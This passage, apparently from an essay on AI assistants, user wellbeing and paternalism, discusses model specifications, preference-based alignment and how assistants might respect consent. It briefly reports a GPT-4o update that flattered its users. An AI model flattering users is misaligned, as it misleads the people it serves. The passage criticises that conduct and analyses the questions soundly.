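These documents state aims, and a model may not meet them. The Model Spec ruled out sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. Sharma and colleagues found Claude writing people's personal messages for them, but those conversations took place before Anthropic published its new constitution, so they can't show whether it has made a difference. A company could find out by randomly assigning some users to an assistant that gives weight to their long-term wellbeing and others to one that simply does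 as they ask, then comparing how the two groups are doing after several months.

### Paternalism and the case for keeping preferences as a check

All these proposals could let someone else decide what is good for a user. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and think it matters most who sets the goal. The woman consents to an assistant's guidance if she asks it to help her keep to her own plans, whereas a company that decides she should sleep more imposes its view on her. They would let people choose an assistant that just follows instructions or one that supports their long-term development or ethical commitments. A Christian could then choose an assistant that meets Skytland and colleagues' standard without imposing it on her neighbours.

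This is a good answer when people actually choose, but many never change the default settings, so the company chooses for them. Consent can also change within a day. The woman asks for the lock at breakfast and wants it removed at one in the morning.

Preferences are still useful for detecting when a standard has gone wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep them as proxies for people's values, but not as the target. Wang expects preference-based methods to remain important, partly because behavioural data are abundant and partly because the alternatives depend more on experts and are therefore less democratic. If most users switch off an assistant's reminders or leave for a competitor, the company should at least have to explain why it thinks the reminders are good for them.

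Such a check should give complaints more weight than silence. The women in Andhra Pradesh whom Nussbaum describes had not complained about their water before they began to discuss it, but their silence did not show that it was clean. But a complaint alone should not settle the question, since people also object to accurate bad news. If the woman dismisses her assistant's reminder ten nights in a row, the assistant could ask her over breakfast whether she still wants one.
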